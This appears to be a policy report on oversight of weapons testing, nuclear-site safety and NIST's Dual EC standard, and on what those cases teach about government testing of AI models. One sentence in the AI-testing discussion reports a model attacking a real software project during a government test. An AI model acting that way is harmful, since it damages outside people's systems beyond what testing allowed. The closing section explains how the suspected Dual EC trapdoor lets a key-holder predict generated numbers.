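Purchasers have complained about the office for most of its existence. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on purchasing laws accused it of unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail. The next year the Pentagon asked Congress to reduce the office's powers, but Congress declined. Jones, who is sympathetic to the defense secretary's deep cuts to the office in 2025, writes that some programme managers see its process as a "black box". They describe long waits for a response, followed by demands for tests that nobody had mentioned at the start. Some of those demands produced important findings,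 he writes, while others caused much rework without making clear what evidence would satisfy the office.

The direct cost of operational testing is small on average. In 2011 the office examined 78 recent programmes and estimated the added cost at about 1 percent of each programme's acquisition cost. But this money is due late in a programme, when development funds are running out, and can take up much of a single year's budget.

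Delay is harder to measure because programmes are usually late for several reasons. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* examined 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months. Problems with conducting the tests contributed to 26 of the delays but were never the only cause. In 87 cases, the programme had to fix a fault that testing had revealed. The director argued that repairs, rather than tests, cause delays. He gave the example of a Navy system for sharing radar tracks that created many duplicates when fitted to a new aircraft. The Navy's own purchasing chief postponed full-rate production until engineers had found and fixed the causes.

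This is a good reply to the claim that testing itself makes weapons late, but it comes from the office being criticized. The study's category for test problems covered test resources, instruments and execution. It had no separate category for the delays many purchasers complain about, the months spent arguing over a plan or waiting for the director's signature.

GAO's 2015 review addressed those arguments more directly. GAO asked the services which of the 454 programmes the director oversaw between 2010 and 2014 had had significant disputes with the office. They named 42, less than a tenth. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the director had raised valid concerns in all of them. Most of these disputes had little effect on cost or schedule.

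Three did have large effects. The director wanted the Navy to use an unmanned ship to test a new destroyer's defences against missiles, because firing realistic threats at a crewed ship was too dangerous. Estimates of the extra cost ranged from $320 million to $470 million, although the office thought the Navy could recover about half by reusing the equipment. Testing the F-35 fighter against current threats required about $491 million for better electronic warfare ranges and laboratories, which other programmes could also use.

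The third dispute concerned the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. The director wanted the Navy to set off explosions underwater near the ship before its first deployment, to test how well its systems would withstand an attack. The Navy preferred to rely on tests of individual components and do the full trial later, because a trial before deployment could delay the ship by one to six months. It carried out the full trial in 2021. The Stimson Center reports that the trial revealed several "survivability improvement opportunities", which the director's office did not describe publicly because the details were classified.

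Neither side can easily prove whether such tests are worth the money, because the cost of a delay appears in the budget while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. The available measurements suggest that seriously damaging disputes are rare, and that those who claim testing is generally obstructive need better evidence than they have offered.

### What carries over to AI models

Several parts of the law would transfer well to AI testing, though this comparison is the report's own and does not come from an existing proposal. An AI tester could have a right to decide which records it needs and a duty to send the legislature the same report it sends the executive. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute has these protections in law, and the June executive order does not require the NSA to report to Congress.

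Insisting on realistic tests would also be useful. A typical user of a dangerous model might be an amateur with a few weeks to spare. A test that only experts carry out excludes that user, just as the early Bradley tests excluded the ammunition. But a realistic test can endanger outsiders, as the UK institute learned when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Testers would need to keep conditions realistic while strictly limiting what the model can reach.

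Some of the rules for testing weapons would need changes before they could apply to AI. They would bar a developer's employees, including the staff that Anthropic offered government testers after the Fable 5 dispute, from taking part in the test or the scoring. Barring them from scoring is sensible, but AI testers often need the developer's help to run an unreleased model or remove its safeguards. A law could allow that help and still require the testers to choose the tasks and judge the results themselves.

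Access would be more difficult for an AI tester. The director has a right to records and data in the Department of Defense, which owns or orders the weapons it tests. Copying section 139 would give an AI tester all the government's information about a company's model but very little of the company's own.

The law protects the director's office from programme managers and purchasing officials, but the director still works for the defense secretary. With Larch, this protection would help if a purchasing official wanted a quick and favourable test, but much less if the minister did. This limit matters for AI because, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the pressure on the company came from the defense secretary himself. A DOT&E for AI could still tell Congress what it had found, but it would depend on the secretary for staff and money.

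An even larger difference is that the director must by law judge whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Larch might get an excellent report by that standard, despite the danger to water utilities. DOT&E does consider safety, but mainly that of the people who use the weapon, such as the crew of the M1A2. A risk tester would need a legal duty to report on what other people could do with the model.

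The report would also have to be tied to a decision other than full-rate production, which the Pentagon can hold back because it is the customer. The Pentagon does not decide when an AI company releases a product to the public. Congress could bar agencies from adopting a model widely until the relevant committees had received a report on its risks, but the company could still release the model commercially. Holding back that release would require the kind of compulsory clearance that the June order disclaims.

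AI models also change too quickly for a single large test before production. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that the traditional sequence of developmental and operational tests does not work for AI. Developers retrain and replace models as conditions change, so testing has to continue after deployment. DOT&E has long dealt with a slower form of this problem. It demanded a new test of the Javelin because the Army had made more than fifty design changes in the three years since the first one. By contrast, Anthropic added a new safeguard to Fable 5 within three weeks of the model's withdrawal.

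Congress has already loosened the rules for software that the Pentagon buys. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints a law of December 2025 that creates an alternative path, without the initial operational test that section 4171 requires, for software programmes started from then on and for others that the secretary selects. Where the director oversees such a programme, the office gets unrestricted access to the raw test data and evaluates it throughout the programme's life. But the office may no longer require a particular test plan or its own approval before tests.

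Many purchases of AI models may fall outside even these rules. The original condition for full-rate production covers only major weapon systems, and a subscription to a commercial model would not normally count as one. In 1997 a programme was normally considered major only if it needed more than $355 million for development or more than $2 billion for procurement. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. The director can designate smaller programmes for oversight, but would need to know about them and have enough staff to oversee them.

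Continuous access to data suits a changing model much better than one test every few years, because it would let a tester notice when an update had made the model more dangerous or weakened its safeguards. But the new path also takes away the director's best bargaining tool. With the P-8A, the director saw that the Navy's plan left out an important test and got it included because the Navy needed his report.

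## The 2025 cuts to the test director's office

The director could bargain with the Navy over the P-8A because his staff had studied the test plan closely enough to see what was missing. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to dismiss most of its staff. He was able to do this with a two-page memorandum, without a change in the law.

### The memorandum and its reasons

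The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. It says these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. The office had to drop them at once and do its legally required work with 30 civilians and 15 military staff, including no more than one senior executive. The other civilians would receive dismissal notices within seven days or return to the armed services that employed them. All the senior executives went on leave immediately.

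Contractors also had to stop supporting the office within seven days. After sixty days the office could ask for some of them back, subject to review by the deputy defense secretary.

The office had no Senate-confirmed director at the time. Raymond O'Toole was acting director, and Hegseth gave the director's duties to Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Quade knew the work, but he came from one of the services whose tests the office reviews.

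The memorandum claims savings of more than $300 million a year without showing the calculation. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, the office cost about $377 million a year, so the claimed savings are roughly four-fifths of its budget. Even cutting a hundred posts at $300,000 each would save only $30 million, and most of the rest would have to come from contracts and test programmes.

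The office's largest known loss was the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the non-profit center that supplied much of its technical analysis. IDA is also one of Mingyan Liu's four candidates for assessing AI models. In June, IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told his staff that the Pentagon had sent a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office and that the institute could not sustain its current staffing. CBS News reported that IDA had been uncertain about its future for months but had considered such an outcome unlikely.

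When Hegseth announced a wider reform of weapons buying that November, he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious argument for moving faster, because a weapon can't protect anyone until it arrives, and soldiers may be safer with an imperfect new system than with an obsolete one. But it supports shorter tests or earlier fielding, and doesn't explain why 30 civilians were the right number to oversee the tests that remained.

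### What the office lost

The best account of the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which the audit office published on 30 June 2026. It gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
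| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained a quarter of the lost posts within about eight months. Most of those went to space and cyber, while the land warfare staff stayed at about a quarter of its former size.

Other counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a higher figure from the same GAO review, 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. CBS News counted 118 civilians. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Some of these figures cover authorised posts and others the people in them, and some may include civilians on the services' payrolls. All the sources agree that the memorandum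 allowed 30 civilians.

The remaining action officers, who each follow a set of weapons programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they named electronic warfare as a particular gap. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with IDA, which managed the database, had stopped. They found it harder to oversee classified programmes because they had lost some of their secure office space.

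The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Action officers took over the deputies' jobs in addition to their own, without the authority to supervise staff. They will find it harder to tell a general that his test plan is inadequate. The director has told GAO that he is trying to turn these jobs into more senior supervisory posts.

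GAO concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's weapons oversight. It reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but no confirmed case. The staffing figures come from the office's own data, which GAO checked. The evidence on workload and risk comes largely from the action officers, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back. But they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to read, and a smaller office would be less likely to discover such shortfalls.

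### Which programmes left the list

According to GAO, the office had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. The total then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross gave different numbers in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They counted 94 programmes removed from a list of 251, which would leave 157, but elsewhere in the letter they wrote of 99 removals. They took the 251 from a letter the department sent on 5 August 2025 and compared it with a list on the test office's public website two days later. GAO used the test office's own data for whole fiscal years. The public list probably omits classified programmes, which would help to explain why it was shorter. Warren's August 2026 letter uses GAO's figures.

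The two lawmakers were also suspicious of the dates. The shorter list was dated 31 July, so the department had apparently given Congress the old total after deciding on the new one. That could have been deception or ordinary confusion between two offices.

Some of the removals did not reduce oversight. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others. But the removals also included the Army's new assault aircraft, which is meant to replace part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet. Warren and Norcross pointed out that the Army was trying to speed up that programme before testing was complete, and this seems a bad time to stop overseeing it.

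The office had also overseen few programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a growing and faster route for buying prototypes and new equipment that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its list. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid realistic testing. Because the law does not expressly require the office to oversee these programmes, the work was easy to cut under an order to drop "non-statutory" functions, even though Congress had funded it.

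### The Golden Dome allegation

Critics suspect that the office was punished for planning to test Golden Dome, one of President Trump's favourite projects. Golden Dome is a proposed network of ground- and space-based interceptors and sensors to defend the United States against missiles. The administration estimated its cost at $175 billion, far above the threshold at which the law requires the office to oversee a program.

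Natasha Bertrand reported for CNN in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that the office sent a memo at the end of April 2025 placing Golden Dome on its list. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was seeking work on Golden Dome. According to Bertrand's sources, the visitors seemed surprised at how much of the office's work the law required and gave no sign that they planned to cut it.

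Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites several people familiar with the decision, who said officials had worried that the office would make Golden Dome slower and more expensive, and had taken their concerns to the White House. One source said the office heard that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The same sources also described long-standing friction with the services and an administration impatient for quick successes. They saw the listing as the final provocation, not the only cause.

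The department denied the connection. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and was about removing redundancies. Hegseth was less absolute when Senator Mark Kelly asked him about it. According to Defense Daily, Hegseth said the concerns were "not specific to Golden Dome" and arose from years of unnecessary delays, which leaves open the possibility that Golden Dome was one of the concerns.

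All the sources for the allegation are anonymous, the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, and at least one of the officials who spoke to CNN was a member of the office. The order of events fits the allegation, but DOGE was cutting offices across the government that spring, including many that had nothing to do with missile defence. The department later acknowledged that DOGE took part in the internal review but did not give the review to Congress. Golden Dome was probably one cause among several, but its importance is impossible to judge without the review.

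Several missile warning and tracking programmes that could become parts of Golden Dome were removed from the oversight list in August 2025. Warren and Norcross found this inexplicable. A merger into a larger programme could explain the removals, but the department had not given reasons for each one.

### Would weapons become less safe?

Some former officials thought the damage might be small. One told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, that equipment was unlikely to become less safe because the services carry out the tests and write the first evaluations. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office's work on test plans but thought its scope had grown over the years. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing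 Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, that "scaling it back might make some sense".

Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, disagreed. He doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, especially the annual report to Congress, which was 498 pages long for 2024.

Kendall's point is reasonable, and a careful review might have found work to drop. The anonymous official's argument is weaker because it assumes that the services' own tests are enough. Army testers had called the M1A2 tank suitable, but the director reported that its turret moved without a command. The official also spoke right after the announcement, before the oversight list shrank and before GAO had interviewed the remaining staff.

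### What Congress did

The first objections came from both parties. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and said they appeared retaliatory. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, said he had questions about a step that "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy".

Congress responded in the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Those majorities are weak evidence of support for the test office, since the act covers almost everything the military does. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

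Section 904 of the act added the secretary's duty to request enough money for the office. It also requires him to fund the director's contracts with federally funded research centers such as IDA, for work ranging from planning tests to drafting reports. The section, which Counsel Stack Legal Research reprints in its notes to the statute, also temporarily protects seven test programmes, including the cyber assessment programme and one on aircraft survivability. Until 30 September 2027, the secretary may not close, merge, transfer or weaken them without first sending Congress a plan and waiting thirty days.

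The act also requires the director to assess, in the annual report, the command and data systems for defending the homeland against missiles. A 2019 law already required a yearly assessment of the country's ballistic missile defences, planned and in service. The secretary therefore could not lawfully take missile defence out of the office's work altogether, whatever the motive for the cuts.

Congress has had less success in getting explanations. In a statement accompanying a 2026 spending act, it told the office to report within sixty days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not done so by May. In August, Warren and other members of the armed services committees sent Hegseth 26 questions, starting with what analysis the memorandum and its savings were based on. In their letter, they argued that the department was not meeting the new requirements on money and outside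 help (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

They also asked why all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. At the end of August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quoted Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. He called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified version of the report but does not require it to keep that version online, so removing the reports may have been lawful. Members of Congress could still publish the copies they receive.

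GAO made no formal recommendations, but it gave Congress several matters to consider. These included whether the law should expressly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing and senior posts. GAO also asked whether the office needs more secure workspace, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data so that ending a contract can't cut off access again.

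The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version a House committee reported on 15 June, would address part of this by requiring a sufficient number of deputy directors, all from the Senior Executive Service. This would restore the office's rank in meetings with generals. The bill also proposes a digital repository of test facilities, but it would not include the test data that officers lost for two months.

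### What the statute protected

The director kept the legal powers over test plans and records, and Congress kept its right to receive the director's report before full-rate production, because a memorandum cannot repeal a law. Hegseth's critics accuse him of weakening the office but not of rewriting its findings.

Hegseth could weaken the office because the law had left him control over its resources. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows that in May 2025 the law already required "sufficient professional staff", but it gave no number and named nobody outside the department to decide what was sufficient. Hegseth set the number at 30 civilians. The later return of 15 posts suggests that even the department judged this too few.

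The budget was only slightly better protected. The office's separate line in the president's budget let Congress see a cut but did not prevent the secretary from proposing one. Outside help had no comparable guarantee, and losing it also undermined the director's seemingly strong right to the department's test data. The director kept that legal right throughout, but for two months the staff could not get the data because a contractor held it.

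Because the director's post was vacant, Hegseth could replace the acting director, O'Toole, without a Senate vote, and he did so in one sentence of the memorandum. The president must explain a director's dismissal to Congress, but that duty does not clearly cover an acting director. The choice of replacement mattered because the director can bring smaller programmes under the office's oversight by treating them as major ones. Hegseth's appointee was performing the director's duties when the oversight list shrank that August.

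An AI tester governed by a similar statute would be vulnerable in the same ways, perhaps more so, because it would need scarce specialists and expensive computing power. A minister who disliked its report on Larch could let the testers finish the report unaltered, then end the contracts they needed to examine the next model.

The December 2025 act improves the office's position on money and outside help, but it still sets no minimum staff and does not restrict acting appointments. It protects the seven test programmes most firmly, because it names them and requires an explanation before a cut. But the secretary grants waivers "through" the director, who may again be a temporary appointee of his own. If the thirty-day rule had covered the office's staff in May 2025, Hegseth would have had to give Congress his reasons before the dismissal notices went out.

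## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: an outside overseer with security clearance

Until 1974 a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress ended this conflict of interest with the Energy Reorganization Act, which divided the commission's work between two agencies. It did so partly to increase public confidence in the industry, according to a letter from House Democrats summarised in Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating commercial reactors. The nuclear weapons sites went to the other agency and later to the Department of Energy, which made the weapons and judged the safety of its own work.

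In 1988, Congress gave these sites an outside overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). During the Cold War, the urgency of building warheads had put production ahead of safety, according to a Library of Congress study cited in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). By the late 1980s that urgency was fading, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that the department could supervise itself. GAO suggests that Congress put the board outside the department because internal overseers might sacrifice safety for output.

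Unlike the Pentagon's test director, who works for the defense secretary, the board's members do not work for the energy secretary. Their experience is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can see enough classified work to oversee it.

### Advice that the secretary must answer

The president appoints the board's five members from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or its contractors or have significant financial ties to them. Members serve five-year terms. The board has its own budget and can hire up to 130 staff.

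The energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary, including classified information. The board can subpoena witnesses and require the secretary to provide reports. It doesn't oversee the safety of the weapons' design, but it has a right to any weapons information it needs for its work on the sites.

The board can also station inspectors at the sites. In 2020 it had ten at five sites, including the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The inspectors watch daily operations and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. Other staff write monthly reports on the other five sites, which have no inspectors.

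For serious problems, the board can make a formal recommendation. It sends the secretary a draft, allows 30 days for comments, then publishes the final version, except for anything classified, and invites the public to comment. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to accept or reject the recommendation and publish the answer. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat or revise its advice, and the secretary must then send Congress a final decision with reasons. A secretary who accepts must send the board a plan within 90 days and normally has a year to carry it out. If the danger is imminent or severe, the president decides instead.

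The board cannot fine anyone, close a building or make a rule. The statute calls the secretary the "operator and regulator" of the sites and describes the board's job as informing him. The board's reviews of new buildings are not allowed to delay construction. The secretary can also decline to carry out a recommendation that would interfere with the yearly requirements for the weapons stockpile, if he reports this to the president and Congress. Congress evidently wanted outside advice on warhead production without giving the board a veto. It did consider going further in 1997, when, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, it asked the board to study the department's proposal to put the sites under external regulators, but the department still regulates them.

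### From a finding to an unfinished rule

Recommendation 2020-1 shows that a public response may not bring a quick result. The board had found that the department's nuclear safety rules did not contain enough firm requirements to protect workers and the public consistently. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) set a deadline of 13 April 2020 for public comments. The Department of Energy's *DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2022) records that the energy secretary accepted the recommendation on 8 September 2021.

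The department's plan centred on a new order to replace ambiguous requirements with clear ones. Experts from the department, the board and industry drafted it together, and the department promised to issue it by 27 December 2024. In May 2025 the department told the board that it could not give a new date for the order or for two related standards until it understood the effects of its own reorganisation. Lee (2026), by then the board's only member, reported this to Congress in January. In July 2026, more than six years after the board published its advice, the department had still not issued the order or the standards.

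The department has done more to carry out other recommendations. By the end of September 2021, it had completed 62 of the 69 actions it had promised after a 2019 recommendation on hazards at Pantex. The board can also follow up after a rejection. When the department rejected advice on the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, the board required yearly reports on improvements there. Such reports help the board track a problem, but the department missed the April 2026 deadline for the latest one without explanation.

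### The 2018 order on access

For years, the department's staff followed a manual, first written together with the board in 1996, that told them to cooperate fully. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had become the "de facto regulator" of all the department's operations, including some unrelated to nuclear weapons. The department was looking for regulations to cut and decided to replace the manual. It showed the board a draft on 26 April 2018 and issued the new rules, Order 140.1, on 14 May. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compares the order with the law before and after Congress intervened:

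| Issue | The department's 2018 order | The law since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges what access the board needs | Omitted the words "as the Board considers necessary" | The board. Access must be "prompt and unfettered", not just "ready". |
| Drafts and internal deliberations | The secretary could withhold them | The board may not publish them, which implies that it may see them |
| Lower-hazard facilities | Exempt from oversight | Access regardless of hazard category |
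| Workers at the sites | Not part of the "public" that the board protects | Expressly part of the board's mission |

The department argued that the manual was out of date and blurred the roles of the department, which owns the sites, and the board, which advises it. The argument had some merit, because the manual let the board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power not in the statute. But the order did much more than correct that error. The department had accepted at least seven recommendations on worker safety since 1990 without disputing the board's authority to make them.

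The change soon affected the board's work. Since at least 1993, its staff had watched specialists at Pantex deliberate over whether the plant's precautions against accidents with nuclear explosives were good enough. In May 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, told the board that its staff could no longer attend these deliberations.

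The board held public hearings in August and November. In September its chairman wrote to the energy secretary that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the board's ability to do its legal duty. The secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder the board. In April 2019 the chairman told a House subcommittee that the board's members unanimously believed the order conflicted with the law.

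Congress sided with the board in the defence act of December 2019. Besides the changes in the table, the act lets the secretary refuse information only to someone who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board and the secretary must each report refusals to Congress twice a year. The department replaced its order in June 2020. GAO concluded that several parts of the old order had been inconsistent with the law even before the amendments.

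GAO also warned that the department could interpret the second ground for refusal too broadly, and recommended that the department and the board agree in writing on what it meant. They signed an agreement in February 2022.

### The same quarrel in 2026

From October 2025 the board's staff again had trouble getting documents. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent the department's site managers a memorandum telling them not to give the board drafts or deliberative information, and to hold back anything they thought might be outside its authority until headquarters had reviewed the request. The officials cited the rule that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but not the next sentence of the statute, which gives the board access to the weapons information it needs. Lee (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter of protest to the energy secretary.

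They argued that the department must protect the confidentiality of executive decisions, and that many buildings at its sites are not defence nuclear facilities. The second point is correct, and the board has no authority over an ordinary office block. But the department also used that point to black out parts of safety reports from Nevada, and the board cannot check whether those parts were irrelevant without reading them.

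Lee (2026) told Congress in July that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and left others unanswered, and called the problems the most significant in the board's history. The board had not been able to complete a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous. Delay can be as damaging as refusal. While the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments, NNSA's leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire safety requirements, contrary to their own experts' analysis.

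This is mainly the board's account, but the memorandum confirms the policy in the department's own words. The dispute was still open in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* on the missing reports, schedules and databases from the Nevada site.

### One member out of five

The board was in a poor position to resist. It needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions, and it had already announced the loss of its quorum once, in October 2023, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*. The Office of the Inspector General (2025), which audits the board, wrote that the board had not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the vacancies began long before Trump's second term.

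The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended on 18 October, and Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, became the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Summers said the White House had nominated nobody, but he understood it was vetting two people (Exchange Monitor, *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*). Lee was still the only member in July 2026 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*).

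Congress had accidentally made this more likely. Members could previously stay past the end of their terms until a successor arrived. The 2019 act, which strengthened the board's access, also ended that right unless a member's departure would leave the board without a quorum. The board had already lost its quorum by October 2025, so Summers could not stay.

A 2022 amendment lets the chair make recommendations without a quorum for only one year, if another member agrees. That year ended in January 2026. The Spokesman-Review reported beforehand that the board would then be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The secretary was always free to reject the board's advice, but after that January he no longer had to answer it in public.

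The board's staff, about 110 people in June 2025 and roughly two-thirds of them in technical posts, continued to work. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. But Lee wrote that some of the department's career officials were citing the missing quorum as a reason not to respond. She replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Her reading fits the statute, which does not make access conditional on one, but the department would have found a full board harder to ignore.

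A full board can also have problems. Two outside assessments in 2018 found that hostility among the members had damaged staff morale and the board's effectiveness. GAO found in 2025 that the board had carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management.

### The six questions

| Question | Answer for the board in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president appoints the members, with the Senate's consent, and chooses the chair. Terms last five years. The board's statute has no rule on removal. |
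| Who controls money and staff? | Congress sets the budget each year. The board hires its own staff, up to 130 people. |
| Who receives the findings? | The energy secretary, Congress and the public. |
| What access is guaranteed? | Everything in the department that the board considers necessary for its work, including classified information. The department is refusing some of it. |
| Who decides on publication? | The board, except for classified and other legally protected information. |
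| What follows a bad result? | The secretary must publicly accept or reject a formal recommendation, but the board has been unable to make one since January 2026. |

### A similar board for AI

The comparison with AI testing is this report's own. The board's history weakens the claim that only a security agency can examine classified work. For most of three decades, people outside the Energy Department saw some of the most secret work in the country, and the department and its contractors usually cooperated. An AI tester outside the Pentagon could also employ people with security clearances, and might station some of them at the NSA.

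But the energy secretary grants the security clearances the board's staff need. If the Department of Defense cleared the people who examined its AI models, it could keep a critic out by delaying their clearance. To prevent this, another agency could issue the clearances, or the law could set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals.

The law should also state who decides what the tester needs to see. The board's law does, but the Energy Department still refused access, so an AI tester would need a remedy that works faster than a complaint to Congress. For example, a defence agency might have to wait to adopt a model widely until the tester confirms that it has received the agency's own test results. The Energy Department's conduct is also a reason to be cautious about moving CAISI there or having the department sponsor outside assessors.

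Finding members would be difficult. Many people who understand frontier models work for developers or own shares in them, and a rule as strict as the board's would exclude them until they cut those ties. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified nuclear safety candidates for the president, and a law on AI testing could set up a similar list. But the nuclear list has not filled the board's seats, because the president does not have to use it.

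A board has one advantage over a single director. Hegseth could put a temporary appointee in charge of the Pentagon's test office, but every new member of the nuclear board needs the Senate's consent. A president who dislikes the board can still leave its seats empty. Congress could keep vacancies from disabling an AI board by letting members stay until their successors arrive and allowing the staff to keep inspecting and publishing without a quorum.

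The biggest difference is that the board inspects government sites, while AI models belong to companies, so copying its right of access would leave the same gap as copying the Pentagon test director's. The nuclear statute offers a partial solution by requiring the contractors who operate the sites to give access as far as their contracts provide. The government could likewise require access in its contracts for AI models. But a company that sold nothing to the government could still refuse, and so could a company like Anthropic once the Pentagon had cancelled its contract.

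The board's procedure would also be too slow. Even if everyone met the shortest deadlines, a recommendation could take 75 days to get an answer, while the June order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its early release.

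## NIST, the NSA and a distrusted encryption standard

The nuclear board employs its own technical experts, so it can check much of what the Energy Department tells it. NIST, the civilian agency that now houses CAISI, could not check the NSA's work in the same way when, in June 2006, it published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA, and nobody at NIST specialised in the mathematics behind it. Cryptographers now widely believe that the NSA built in a secret way to predict the numbers it generates.

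### How the suspected trapdoor works

Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A computer usually collects a little real randomness and uses a formula to generate many more numbers from it. At each step, the formula uses a secret number, called the internal state, to produce an output and a new state. Some outputs become keys, but the computer sends others unencrypted over the internet, so outputs must reveal nothing about the state.

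Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by 7 means adding seven copies of it. Multiplication is quick even for enormous numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the resulting point to the multiplier. If the generator's current state is the number s, it computes the point sQ to get its output and the point sP to get its next state. It uses only the horizontal coordinate of each point, and it drops the first 16 bits of the output.

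Suppose someone knows a number e such that P = eQ. From an output, they reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by e:

e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

The point sP gives the attacker the next state, which lets them calculate every later output. For example, if e is 5 and the state is 7, the output reveals 7Q. Five times 7Q is 35Q, which is the same point as 7P because P is 5Q. The attacker can therefore calculate 7P without learning that the state was 7.

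The 16 missing bits are only a small obstacle. They leave 65,536 possibilities, about half of which match points on the curve, and a little more output is enough to identify the right one.

Whoever chooses Q can easily know e by picking a secret number d, setting Q = dP, and calculating e from d. An outsider who has only P and Q cannot find either number. A designer could have ruled out a trapdoor by using a public procedure to derive Q from an arbitrary text, but the standard contained no explanation of where Q came from.

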